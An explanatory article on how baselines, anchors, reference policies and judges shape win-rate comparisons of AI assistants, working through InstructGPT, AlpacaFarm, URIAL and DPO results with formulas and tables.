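# Choosing Baselines When Comparing AI Assistants for Helpfulness and Harmlessness

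## What a baseline is in a preference evaluation

In a preference evaluation of conversational AI assistants, a judge, either a person or another AI model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Researchers rely on this method because most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer. The baseline is whatever the assistant under test is compared with, and the result depends on the baseline as much as on the assistant.

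*HELM Instruct*, by Zhang, Mai and colleagues, gives the example of two responses to a prompt about how to get rid of the smell in gym shoes. Response A suggests, in two sentences, washing the shoes with a mild detergent and air-drying them, or using a shoe deodorizer. Response B lists seven steps, including baking soda and a night in the freezer. One judge may pick B for its detail, and another may pick A because it gets to the point.

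A single choice like this is weak evidence, so evaluators compare the same two models on hundreds of prompts and average the results. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie usually as one half. If model A wins on 290 of 500 prompts, ties on 40 and loses on 170, its win rate against model B is (290 + 20) / 500, or 62%, and B's win rate against A is 38%.

The 62% depends on both assistants, so it would change if A faced a different opponent, even if A stayed the same. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on human judgements. Contractors preferred its responses to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. When GPT-3 got a few worked examples in its prompt, the figure fell to 71%. Against GPT-3 after further training on T0, a collection of public language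 tasks, it was 79%. InstructGPT therefore has no single win rate, and a paper that reported only the 85% would make it look better than one that reported only the 71%.

A win rate also doesn't measure how good the winner is. Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had a rating of 1162 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between pairs of responses, but nobody could work out from that rating whether the model made things up 1% of the time or 50%.

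### From base model to assistant

The baseline models in the InstructGPT comparison differ mostly in how much training they have had, and most baselines in this field come from those stages of training.

An AI assistant starts as a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. This gives it a great deal of knowledge, but no particular habit of doing what a user asks. The easiest remedy is a prompt. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in front of each request. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate, and a large model continues in the same way. However, the model has to process all those words again with every request. Context distillation avoids this by training the model to behave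 without the prompt as it would with it. Contractors slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it over the distilled one about 53% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) goes further and trains the model to reproduce example responses. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 training prompts. An SFT model learns from examples of good responses, without any worse responses labeled for comparison.

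Preference training adds that information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A separate reward model learns to predict these rankings and gives any response a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm, in most early work proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the assistant to write higher-scoring responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shorter method, DPO, which trains the assistant directly on the preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

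Best-of-n uses a reward model without further training the assistant. The assistant writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called this rejection sampling and mostly used n = 16. Rafailov and colleagues went up to n = 128 for dialogue. The method takes a lot of compute to run, since the assistant must write n responses to every request, but it is a hard baseline for any new training method to beat.

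Developers do not always use all of these stages or follow this order. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, skipped supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and applied RLHF to a context-distilled model. Their paper therefore has no SFT model of that kind to compare with.

### Three meanings of one word

Researchers use "baseline" and "reference" for three different things, often within one paper.

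A *training baseline* is a model produced by a simpler or rival method. It shows what the new method adds. If RLHF beats SFT, for example, the preference data and extra machinery have helped. An *anchor* is the fixed opponent whose responses are compared with those of every model in the study, so that the models' win rates are comparable. A *reference policy* ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training) is a frozen copy of a model used during training. Training penalises the assistant for drifting too far from it, because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on.

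Judges do not compare responses with the reference policy as such. Some preference methods don't even use one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists ORPO among these reference-free methods. A paper on such a method can still have a complete set of training baselines.

The InstructGPT paper contains all three. Its training baselines are GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prompt, the SFT model, and two versions of GPT-3 trained further on the public task collections FLAN and T0. Its anchor is the largest SFT model, also one of the baselines, which Ouyang and colleagues chose because its performance was "near the middle of the pack". The reference policy is a different SFT model, so "the SFT model" in that paper can mean either one. The reference policy went through the demonstrations twice, with some ordinary pretraining text mixed in, whereas the SFT baselines went through them sixteen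 times.

Other papers divide the roles differently. Bai and colleagues use a single context-distilled model with 52 billion parameters as the starting point of training, the reference policy and the anchor. Rafailov and colleagues use human-written summaries as the anchor when measuring win rates on summarisation, and call those summaries the baseline. A page later, they use "baseline" to mean best-of-n.

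Mistaking the reference model for the baseline can reverse the meaning of a result. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a small SFT model of the Mistral family further with DPO, using the SFT model itself as the reference policy. They compared both models with a version of GPT-4, a far stronger model, on the roughly 800 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The SFT model scored 7.57 and the DPO model scored 16.25, where the score is a percentage win rate corrected for response length. DPO therefore more than doubled the score. A reader who takes the "reference model" to be the opponent will instead conclude that the DPO model loses to its own starting point five times out of six, and that the training made the model much worse.

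Liu and colleagues then changed only the reference policy, keeping the anchor the same, and reported the best result for each choice. The score rose to 20.25 with a stronger Mistral model as the reference policy and fell to 15.37 with a much larger Llama model. These scores changed because a new reference policy produces a different assistant, whereas a new anchor changes the score of the same assistant. Readers of a win-rate table need to know which of the two changed.

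### Who judges, and by what standard

Human judges are usually paid contractors or crowdworkers, or volunteers on a site such as Chatbot Arena. Since 2023, AI judges have done much of the work. An AI judge is a capable language model that receives the prompt and the responses and gives a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes two set-ups. The judge either scores a single response or chooses between two, and win rates are calculated from those choices.

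Early evidence for AI judges was encouraging. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%. Both figures exclude ties, which AI judges handle poorly. When GPT-4.1 judged a set of Chatbot Arena conversations for *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), it called a tie in only 4.25% of the single-turn cases and often picked the opposite winner from the human voter. AI judges also match human ratings more closely on dataset averages than on individual responses. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings correlated with those of two groups of human raters at 0.66 and 0.56 for individual responses, and at 0.85 and 0.90 when averaged over whole datasets. AI judges also have systematic biases, so their verdicts still have to be checked against human preferences.

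The instructions given to the judge matter as much as the choice of judge. Askell and colleagues call an assistant helpful if it makes a clear attempt to do what the user asks, and harmless if, among other things, it avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to assist in dangerous acts. These criteria don't conflict on most requests, but they do when a user asks for help building a bomb. Refusing is more harmless but, to that user, less helpful. A judge told only to choose the better response has to decide which criterion matters more, and two judges can make opposite decisions.

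For this reason, Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. Some crowdworkers asked the assistant for ordinary help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. Others tried to provoke it into bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the more *harmful* response, so the assistant should learn to avoid the responses they picked. The two sets of judgements conflicted so strongly that reward models trained on only one set did far worse than chance at predicting the other.

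Ouyang and colleagues used a single overall preference throughout but changed what it meant. While collecting training data, they told contractors to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks, with an exception when one response was much more helpful, only slightly less safe, and the stakes were low. Both instructions are defensible, but they give "preferred" different meanings, so win rates from the two stages should not be compared as if they measured the same thing.

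### From win rates to scores

One win rate is enough to compare two models, but 22 models form 231 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Many benchmarks therefore compare every model with one anchor. Another option is to give each model a single score, chosen so that the scores fit the win rates as closely as possible. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that a plain average of a model's wins is inadequate because it ignores the strength of the opponents.

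The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives model *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. The predicted win rates depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding 5 to every strength doesn't change them. Because the scale has no natural zero, researchers have to choose one, often by setting the anchor's strength to a round number. Preference training uses the same formula to link the reward model's scores for two responses to the chance that a person prefers the first.

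Elo scores, familiar from chess, express the same relation on a different scale:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

For a model that is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so a lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of 64%. A lead of 200 points corresponds to 76%, and one of 400 points to 91%. Conversely, InstructGPT's 85% win rate against plain GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 300 points, and its 71% against GPT-3 with a prompt to about 155. Bai and colleagues print the formula with only "difference in Elo score", which has to be the opponent's score minus the model's own for the result to be correct.

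In chess, Elo ratings change after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of play. Chatbot Arena first computed its ratings this way and later switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. In many papers on assistants, "Elo" refers to Bradley-Terry strengths on the Elo scale.

These formulas can also estimate the win rate between two models that were never compared directly. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that A beats B equal A's odds against the anchor divided by B's odds against the same anchor. For the scores Liu and colleagues report, 16.25 and 7.57, this gives the DPO model a win rate of roughly 70% over the SFT model it started from, or a lead of about 150 Elo points.

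Such estimates deserve some caution, and figures in two of the papers above can be used to test them. Rafailov and colleagues found that, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time and PPO beat them 57% of the time. From these rates, Bradley-Terry predicts that DPO beats PPO 54% of the time. In a direct comparison, with a slightly different sampling setting for DPO, GPT-4 preferred DPO in 54% of cases and people did in 58%. The estimate was less accurate for InstructGPT. Against the SFT anchor, InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time and the T0 model won 26.8%, which implies that InstructGPT should beat the T0 model 88% of the time. The measured figure was 79%, plus or minus 4. This gap is larger than the margins of error, though the figures may come from different samples of prompts.

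Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, advise against comparing models through an anchor when there are three models or fewer, or when the study has a natural baseline. For example, to find out whether DPO improved on SFT, a researcher should have the judge compare the DPO model directly with the SFT model.

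## Listing the baselines a claim needs

A paper on a new training method usually makes several claims, and each needs its own baseline. Suppose a team fine-tunes an untuned model on example responses, collects preferences, and then trains the model on them with a new method. If judges prefer the result to the untuned model, some part of the process helped, but the comparison can't show which. Fine-tuning on the example responses may account for the whole improvement.

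It helps to write down the claim and then ask how a sceptic could explain the same result more simply. The right baseline has everything in that simpler explanation and lacks only what the claim is about. "Training helped" needs the untuned model, preferably with a good prompt, since a sceptic will answer that the model could already do the task if prompted well. "Preferences add something beyond examples" needs an SFT model. "Reinforcement learning adds something beyond reranking" needs best-of-n with the same reward model. "This algorithm beats that one" needs the rival algorithm, run with the same starting model and preference pairs.

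### The ladder of baselines

These baselines form a ladder, with the new method at the top.

| Baseline | What goes into it | What a win over it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | Pretraining only | Training helped |
| Prompted or context-distilled model | A description and examples of good behaviour | Training does more than a good prompt |
| SFT on demonstrations | Thousands of example responses | Preferences add something beyond examples |
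| SFT on preferred responses | The winning response of each preference pair, as a further example | The losing responses matter too |
| Best-of-n | A reward model that picks among the SFT model's responses | Reinforcement learning adds something beyond reranking |
| Established preference method, such as PPO or DPO | Preference pairs and a known algorithm | The new algorithm is better than the known one |

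A comparison with the untuned model is clean only if the researchers know all the training that followed. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares 14 base models with the further-trained versions their developers released. The developers did not fully disclose their recipes, which may mix SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, so the comparison can measure the effect of the whole process but not of any one stage. The label "base" also needs checking. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) lists Phi-3.5-mini-instruct among its base models, although that model had already been trained to follow instructions.

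SFT on preferred responses trains the SFT model further on the winning responses and discards the losing ones. A preference dataset adds new prompts and responses as well as verdicts, so a model might beat plain SFT simply by training on more text. If preference training also beats SFT on preferred responses, the contrast between good and bad responses has probably contributed something.

A best-of-n baseline separates the effect of the reward model from the effect of reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses the reward model only to choose among the SFT model's responses, while reinforcement learning uses it to train the model to respond differently. If both methods perform equally well with the same reward model, the improvement comes from the reward model.

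### AlpacaFarm, one baseline at a time

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured most of these baselines under one protocol. Its models are long out of date, but the results show how each baseline changes the conclusion.

The experiments started from LLaMA 7B, an untuned model with seven billion parameters. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 instructions with example responses produced the SFT model, which then wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers chose the better response in each pair. Every preference method started from this SFT model and used these 10,000 pairs. PPO and expert iteration also used 20,000 instructions without responses. In PPO, the model generated its own responses to these instructions during training, while expert iteration collected best-of-n responses and fine-tuned the SFT model on them.

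Dubois and colleagues built a test set of 805 instructions from five public collections. Crowdworkers compared each model's responses with those of the anchor, Davinci003, an OpenAI model that performed about as well as the models being tested.

| Model | Human win rate against Davinci003 | PPO's lead, in points | Estimated win rate of PPO over this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 6.5% | 48.6 | 95% |
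| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% | 10.8 | 61% |
| SFT continued on preferred responses | 37.9% | 17.2 | 67% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 9.4 | 59% |
| Best-of-n | 50.7% | 4.4 | 54% |
| PPO | 55.1% | | |

The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the win rates against Davinci003, so it holds estimates and not measurements.

SFT and PPO together raise the win rate by 48.6 points, and SFT accounts for 37.8 of those points, or 78%. Its share is larger on the Elo scale, about 423 of 499 points, or 85%, because a model near the bottom of the percentage scale must become much stronger to win a few more comparisons. If the paper had reported only the untuned model and PPO, the whole gain would have appeared to come from PPO.

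With the SFT model back in the table, the gain from preference training is 10.8 points. Best-of-n achieves 6.4 of these without further training of the assistant, and PPO adds only 4.4. Without the best-of-n result, a reader would probably credit all 10.8 points to reinforcement learning. Leaving statistical error aside, a paper could therefore report an improvement of 48.6, 10.8 or 4.4 points for the same PPO model, depending on which baselines it includes.

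Expert iteration trains the model on best-of-n responses so that it needs to generate only one response per prompt, but it kept only 1.4 of the 6.4 points gained by reranking. PPO scored 9.4 points higher than expert iteration. Reinforcement learning therefore improved rather little on reranking itself, but much more on expert iteration, the obvious way to train reranking into the model.

Continuing SFT on the preferred responses lowered the win rate by 6.4 points, so extra training on good responses does not explain PPO's success. A paper with this as its only SFT baseline would have reported a 17.2-point lead for PPO, so the table also needs the plain SFT model. More demonstrations did not help either. When Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on all 52,000 available examples, it won 40.7% of the time, slightly less than the version trained on 10,000.

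Dubois and colleagues also ran the study with AI models in place of the crowdworkers, to see whether a simulation would rank the methods as people did. DPO appears only in this version, where it and PPO both scored 46.8%. The human results therefore can't establish that PPO was the best preference method available. The tie also counts against the paper's suggestion that a separate reward model may be important. Dubois and colleagues based this suggestion on the poor results of two other methods that learn directly from the pairs, but DPO also learns directly from the pairs.

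The simulated results also show why a comparison between two algorithms still needs the SFT model as a baseline. Quark and reward conditioning both started from an SFT model that scored 36.7%. Quark, which repeatedly trains a model on its own highest-scoring responses, scored 35.6%. Reward conditioning, which trains on both responses in each pair with a label for good or bad, scored 32.4%. A paper that compared only these two would have reported that Quark did better, without showing that both scored below the SFT model.

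All these figures come from one small model and from fairly simple requests without follow-up questions. Part of the gain from preferences may also come from longer responses, since the crowdworkers chose the longer response 62% of the time. The SFT model's responses averaged 278 characters, those from best-of-16 averaged 565, and PPO's averaged between 496 and 683, depending on how long training ran. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the untuned model wrote the longest responses, averaging 950 characters, and nearly always lost.

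A comparison with ChatGPT shows how much length can distort such results. The PPO model, with only seven billion parameters, had a win rate of 55.1%, higher than ChatGPT's 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues think this was probably because they had asked ChatGPT to keep its responses under 1,000 characters. In a similar automatic evaluation without the limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the PPO model 44%.

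### The prompted model

AlpacaFarm has no well-prompted untuned model, so it is unclear how many of SFT's 37.8 points a good prompt would have supplied with little effort. Researchers often leave this baseline out, and an untuned model without a prompt is a poor substitute. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report that such models may respond to a plain request by repeating the question, making up further questions or adding background without answering. This may explain LLaMA 7B's very long responses in AlpacaFarm. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of their tests with contractors because these models were very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or to stop at the right place.

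A prompt removes much of this handicap. InstructGPT, for example, beat GPT-3 less often when GPT-3 had a prompt. Two researchers on Askell's team wrote the team's fourteen-conversation prompt without tuning it on any test, and a version with only one conversation seemed to do worse.

Lin and colleagues took more care over the wording. Their prompt, URIAL, has about 1,000 tokens (roughly 670 words). It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three examples in a deliberate style: a friendly opening, a detailed list where suitable, and a short summary. They used OpenAI models to score responses to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The untuned Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with ordinary examples and 4.33 with URIAL. The official chat version, which had gone through SFT and RLHF, averaged 4.47, so URIAL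 closed about nine tenths of the gap between the bare template and the chat version. Two stronger untuned models scored higher with URIAL than their official tuned versions did, Mistral 7B by 4.63 to 4.44 and Llama-2-70B by 4.74 to 4.67.

Lin and colleagues offer an explanation for this success. They took responses from Llama-2-7B's chat version and checked, token by token, what the untuned model would have written next. At 77.7% of positions, the untuned model's most probable token was the one the chat model had used, and at 92.2% the chat model's token was among the untuned model's top three. Most of the differences were in words that set the style, such as "However" or "Thank". This makes it plausible that a few examples can achieve much of what tuning does. It does not show that tuning is trivial, because the untuned model was given the chat model's preceding words at every step, and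 one different word early on can change the rest of a response.

Later tests were less favourable to prompting. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared nine untuned models prompted with URIAL against their official tuned versions on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. The tuned version averaged higher in all nine cases. On first turns, URIAL scored higher for two models, both from the original study. On second turns, it scored far lower than tuning. The untuned GPT-4 scored 5.04 with URIAL, while the released GPT-4 scored 9.03.

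URIAL's examples contain only single questions and answers, which partly explains the weak second turns. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, while the tuned version scored 7.73. The prompt for a prompted baseline should therefore include example conversations like those in the test.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the sampling settings were partly responsible for the result. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable next token, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings and no examples, the untuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns, close to the 7.00 it reached with URIAL. Other settings lowered the untuned model's score considerably but hardly affected the tuned model's. An untuned baseline with unsuitable settings can therefore make almost any training look effective.

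When examples are scarce, prompting is a competitive alternative to SFT. Zhao and colleagues put the same examples either in the prompt or in the training data. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods had almost the same first-turn scores with up to 50 examples, and SFT kept improving with more. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. SFT was better on second turns throughout.

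More recent evidence points to a similar limit. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much added information an untuned model needs to reach a given score, whether the information comes as a prompt, training data or new weights. They tested SmolLM3 and Olmo3 models on school mathematics, translation and following instructions with checkable requirements. About half a kilobyte of added information raised Olmo3-32B's mathematics accuracy from below 30% to 72.2%. Prompts mostly worked best when the least information was added, but their gains were usually modest, and fine-tuning on more data raised scores further.

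The best scores that Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from the untuned SmolLM3 were 58.4% in mathematics and 49.6% on instructions, while the developers' fully post-trained version reached 82.8% and 70.5%. That post-training included training data for both tasks, which may explain some of the difference. None of these tasks measures human preference, so the results don't show how often people would prefer the prompted model. They do suggest that a prompt still recovers enough of the gain to be included in the comparison, and that a well-trained assistant should beat it.

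An untuned model's results vary with the prompt, so a reliable baseline averages them over several prompts and over both orders of the answer options, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does. The trained model should also get a good prompt, because prompting can still improve results after training. In *P-Aligner* (2025), a system that rewrites users' instructions before an assistant receives them improved the results of Gemma-2-SimPO, a model that had already gone through preference training, by 8.69% on average.

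For context distillation, Askell and colleagues trained the new model to minimise

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here *C* is the prompt, *X* is ordinary text, *p*₀ is the original model and *p*θ is the model in training. The loss is zero when the model in training, without the prompt, gives the same probabilities as the original model does with it.

Context distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself, as an example from Askell and colleagues shows. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list assigns more probability to such lists, but does not predict 64 straight away. A context-distilled model is a useful baseline for a preference-trained model because both have changed weights and run without a long prompt, but the distilled model's additional training uses no human data beyond the prompt.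 If the preference-trained model does better, the improvement is unlikely to come from the prompt or from further training alone.

### What best-of-n costs

A larger n does not always make best-of-n a stronger baseline. With human preferences, Dubois and colleagues found that win rates rose with n up to a point and then fell. The reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly, so having more responses to choose from makes it more likely to select one that scores well for a bad reason. They label the 50.7% figure best-of-1024 in their main results, but elsewhere they report a 51% win rate for best-of-16 and put the best n at around 16. The discrepancy matters because best-of-1024 requires generating 64 times as many responses per prompt as best-of-16.

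In AlpacaFarm, generating best-of-16 responses to 20,000 instructions took about four hours on a machine with eight A100 processors. PPO reached its best performance in less than two hours on the same machine. At those rates, the extra sampling takes as much machine time as the entire PPO run after some 10,000 to 12,000 requests.

Best-of-n generates n responses per request, and whether that makes it an unfair baseline depends on the claim. If the claim is that reinforcement learning teaches a model something reranking can't, the extra compute is irrelevant, and researchers should use the n that works best. If the claim is about which assistant to deploy, a comparison that ignores the extra compute favours best-of-n. A PPO model that only ties with best-of-16 is then the better choice, because it delivers the same quality from one response. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by adding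 expert iteration, which also generates one response per request, or by using the reward model to pick from sixteen of the PPO model's responses as well.

If a new method uses extra computation for each request, it needs a baseline with the same budget. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) makes this comparison for Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. With models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, both performed worse than plain repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens.

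Equal budgets require a common unit, and the number of responses can be misleading. In AlpacaFarm, PPO's responses were roughly twice as long as the SFT model's, so best-of-16 produced perhaps seven to nine times as much text as PPO, not sixteen times. Models that reason at length before answering make the problem worse. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* counts responses rather than tokens, which is partly why its experiments switch off the trained models' "thinking" mode. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) warns that when an untuned model is compared with a reinforcement-learned one, the result at one budget may not hold at another, so it is safer to report several values of n.

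Better sampling can also strengthen the untuned model without a reward model. Karan and Du's power sampling raises the probability of each whole response to a power, usually the fourth, so that a response twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. Since nobody can calculate this for every possible response, the algorithm repeatedly rewrites a draft from a random point onwards and tends to keep versions that are more probable under the model. In their main setting, it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

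On a set of competition mathematics problems, the untuned Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.8% with ordinary sampling and 70.6% with power sampling. The same model solved 74.0% after reinforcement learning on similar problems. Power sampling alone therefore gained 20.8 points, compared with 24.2 from reinforcement learning. On the everyday requests of AlpacaEval 2, power sampling scored 8.59, the reinforcement-learned model 7.62 and the untuned model 7.05. The AlpacaEval result is weak evidence against preference training, because the reinforcement-learned model was trained on mathematics, not preferences.

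Power sampling does less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that it raised an untuned Qwen3 model's score from 9.58% to 13.75% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Taking the most probable token at each step gave 13.33% with a fraction of the computation. Across two AIME exams and two model sizes, reinforcement learning scored about 5 to 14 points higher than power sampling.

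## Building supervised and preference-trained baselines on equal terms

Most papers on preference training compare it with SFT, so their conclusions depend on how the researchers built the SFT model. The two methods use different data and minimise different losses, so researchers can't give both models the same training. They have to choose what to make equal, and that choice can decide which method performs better in the comparison.

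### What each method optimises

Let *x* be a prompt, *y* a response, and π_θ(*y*|*x*) the probability that a model with weights θ gives response *y* to prompt *x*. SFT minimises

$$L_{SFT}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over a dataset *D* of prompts and example responses. The loss falls as the model gives the examples more probability. A different response that is just as good earns nothing. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning in which only an exact copy of the example earns a reward.

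RLHF trains the model on responses that it writes itself. With *r*(*x*, *y*) as the reward model's score, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalizes drift from the reference policy π_ref. The divergence D_KL is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and β scales the penalty.

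DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, set out the derivation. For any reward, the model that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Solving for the reward gives *r* = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log *Z*(*x*). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

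$$L_{DPO}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

The average is over preference pairs, where *y*_w is the preferred response and *y*_l is the rejected one. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability.

A small example shows how differently the two losses behave. DPO usually starts with the model identical to its reference policy, so both log ratios are zero, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, however good or bad the model is. The table shows how the losses for a single pair change with its log-probabilities when β = 0.1. Log-probabilities are in nats, and a rise of 2 nats makes a response about 7.4 times as probable.

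| Change for preferred response | Change for rejected response | Change in SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +2 | +2 | −2 | 0.693 |
| +2 | −2 | −2 | 0.513 |
| −1 | −5 | +1 | 0.513 |

The second row could result from SFT on the preferred response. Two responses to one prompt often share much of their wording, so training on one can make both more probable. The SFT loss falls by 2, but the DPO loss doesn't change because the model doesn't favour the preferred response any more than before. In the last row, the DPO loss improves even though the preferred response becomes less probable. Neither loss can therefore fairly measure a model trained on the other, so the comparison needs a judge who reads the responses.

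*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an extreme case in which a model can write only three responses and the data contain one judgement, that the first is better than the second. The SFT loss reaches zero only when the first response has a probability of 1. The DPO loss can be zero when the first has a probability of 0.2, the second 0, and the third, which nobody has judged, 0.8.

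Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, produced a similar contrast in a real model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. SFT moved the model towards its training examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. When both responses in each pair had three headings, DPO barely changed the average, which was 6.1.

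PPO also learns from bad responses by lowering the probability of those that score below average. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call this a "negative gradient". They found that methods that use a negative gradient, or responses freshly sampled from the model being trained, generally beat purely supervised ones. But supervised training can work well when the starting model already gives the best responses a high probability, so the gap between an SFT baseline and a preference method depends partly on the starting model.

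### Which responses the SFT baseline imitates

"SFT" in a results table can mean training on any of several kinds of response. The traditional choice is human demonstrations, like those that contractors wrote for InstructGPT. Beating this baseline shows that the preference data helped, but not that the judgements in that data did.

SFT on the preferred responses controls for the extra prompts and text. It lowered the win rate in AlpacaFarm, and later results vary with the quality of the responses. Matrenok and colleagues tested two starting models on two preference datasets, with these length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

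| Starting model | Preference data | Before training | SFT on preferred responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT | Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 23.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT | UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 9.8% | 39.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 25.3% | 42.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 13.4% | 38.8% |

The responses in Magpie-Air come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is stronger than either starting model, and SFT on them improved one of the two. Matrenok and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's responses as much lower in quality, and SFT on them made both models worse. A large part of DPO's lead over SFT on UltraFeedback therefore comes from that decline.

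The comparison favours DPO in two other ways. Each DPO figure is the best of 54 configurations, while SFT had one recipe. Some configurations also replaced the dataset's responses with the starting model's own, and most of the best UltraFeedback results came from these. There, the SFT and DPO models learned from different text, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the rejected responses.

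SFT on both responses in each pair controls for all the text in the preference data and leaves out only the labels showing which response was preferred. If this baseline matches DPO, the labels were probably unnecessary. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, come close to this design with EduFeedback, a set of synthetic conversations between students and tutors. They made preference pairs by treating the tutor's first reply as preferred and the next reply as rejected. An SFT model trained on the full conversations learns to imitate both replies.

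A more direct test of the preference labels is to reverse them and still train with DPO. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller Llama model, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the preferences, the score fell to 63.2 instead. The differences are small but in the expected directions, and both models trained on the same text.

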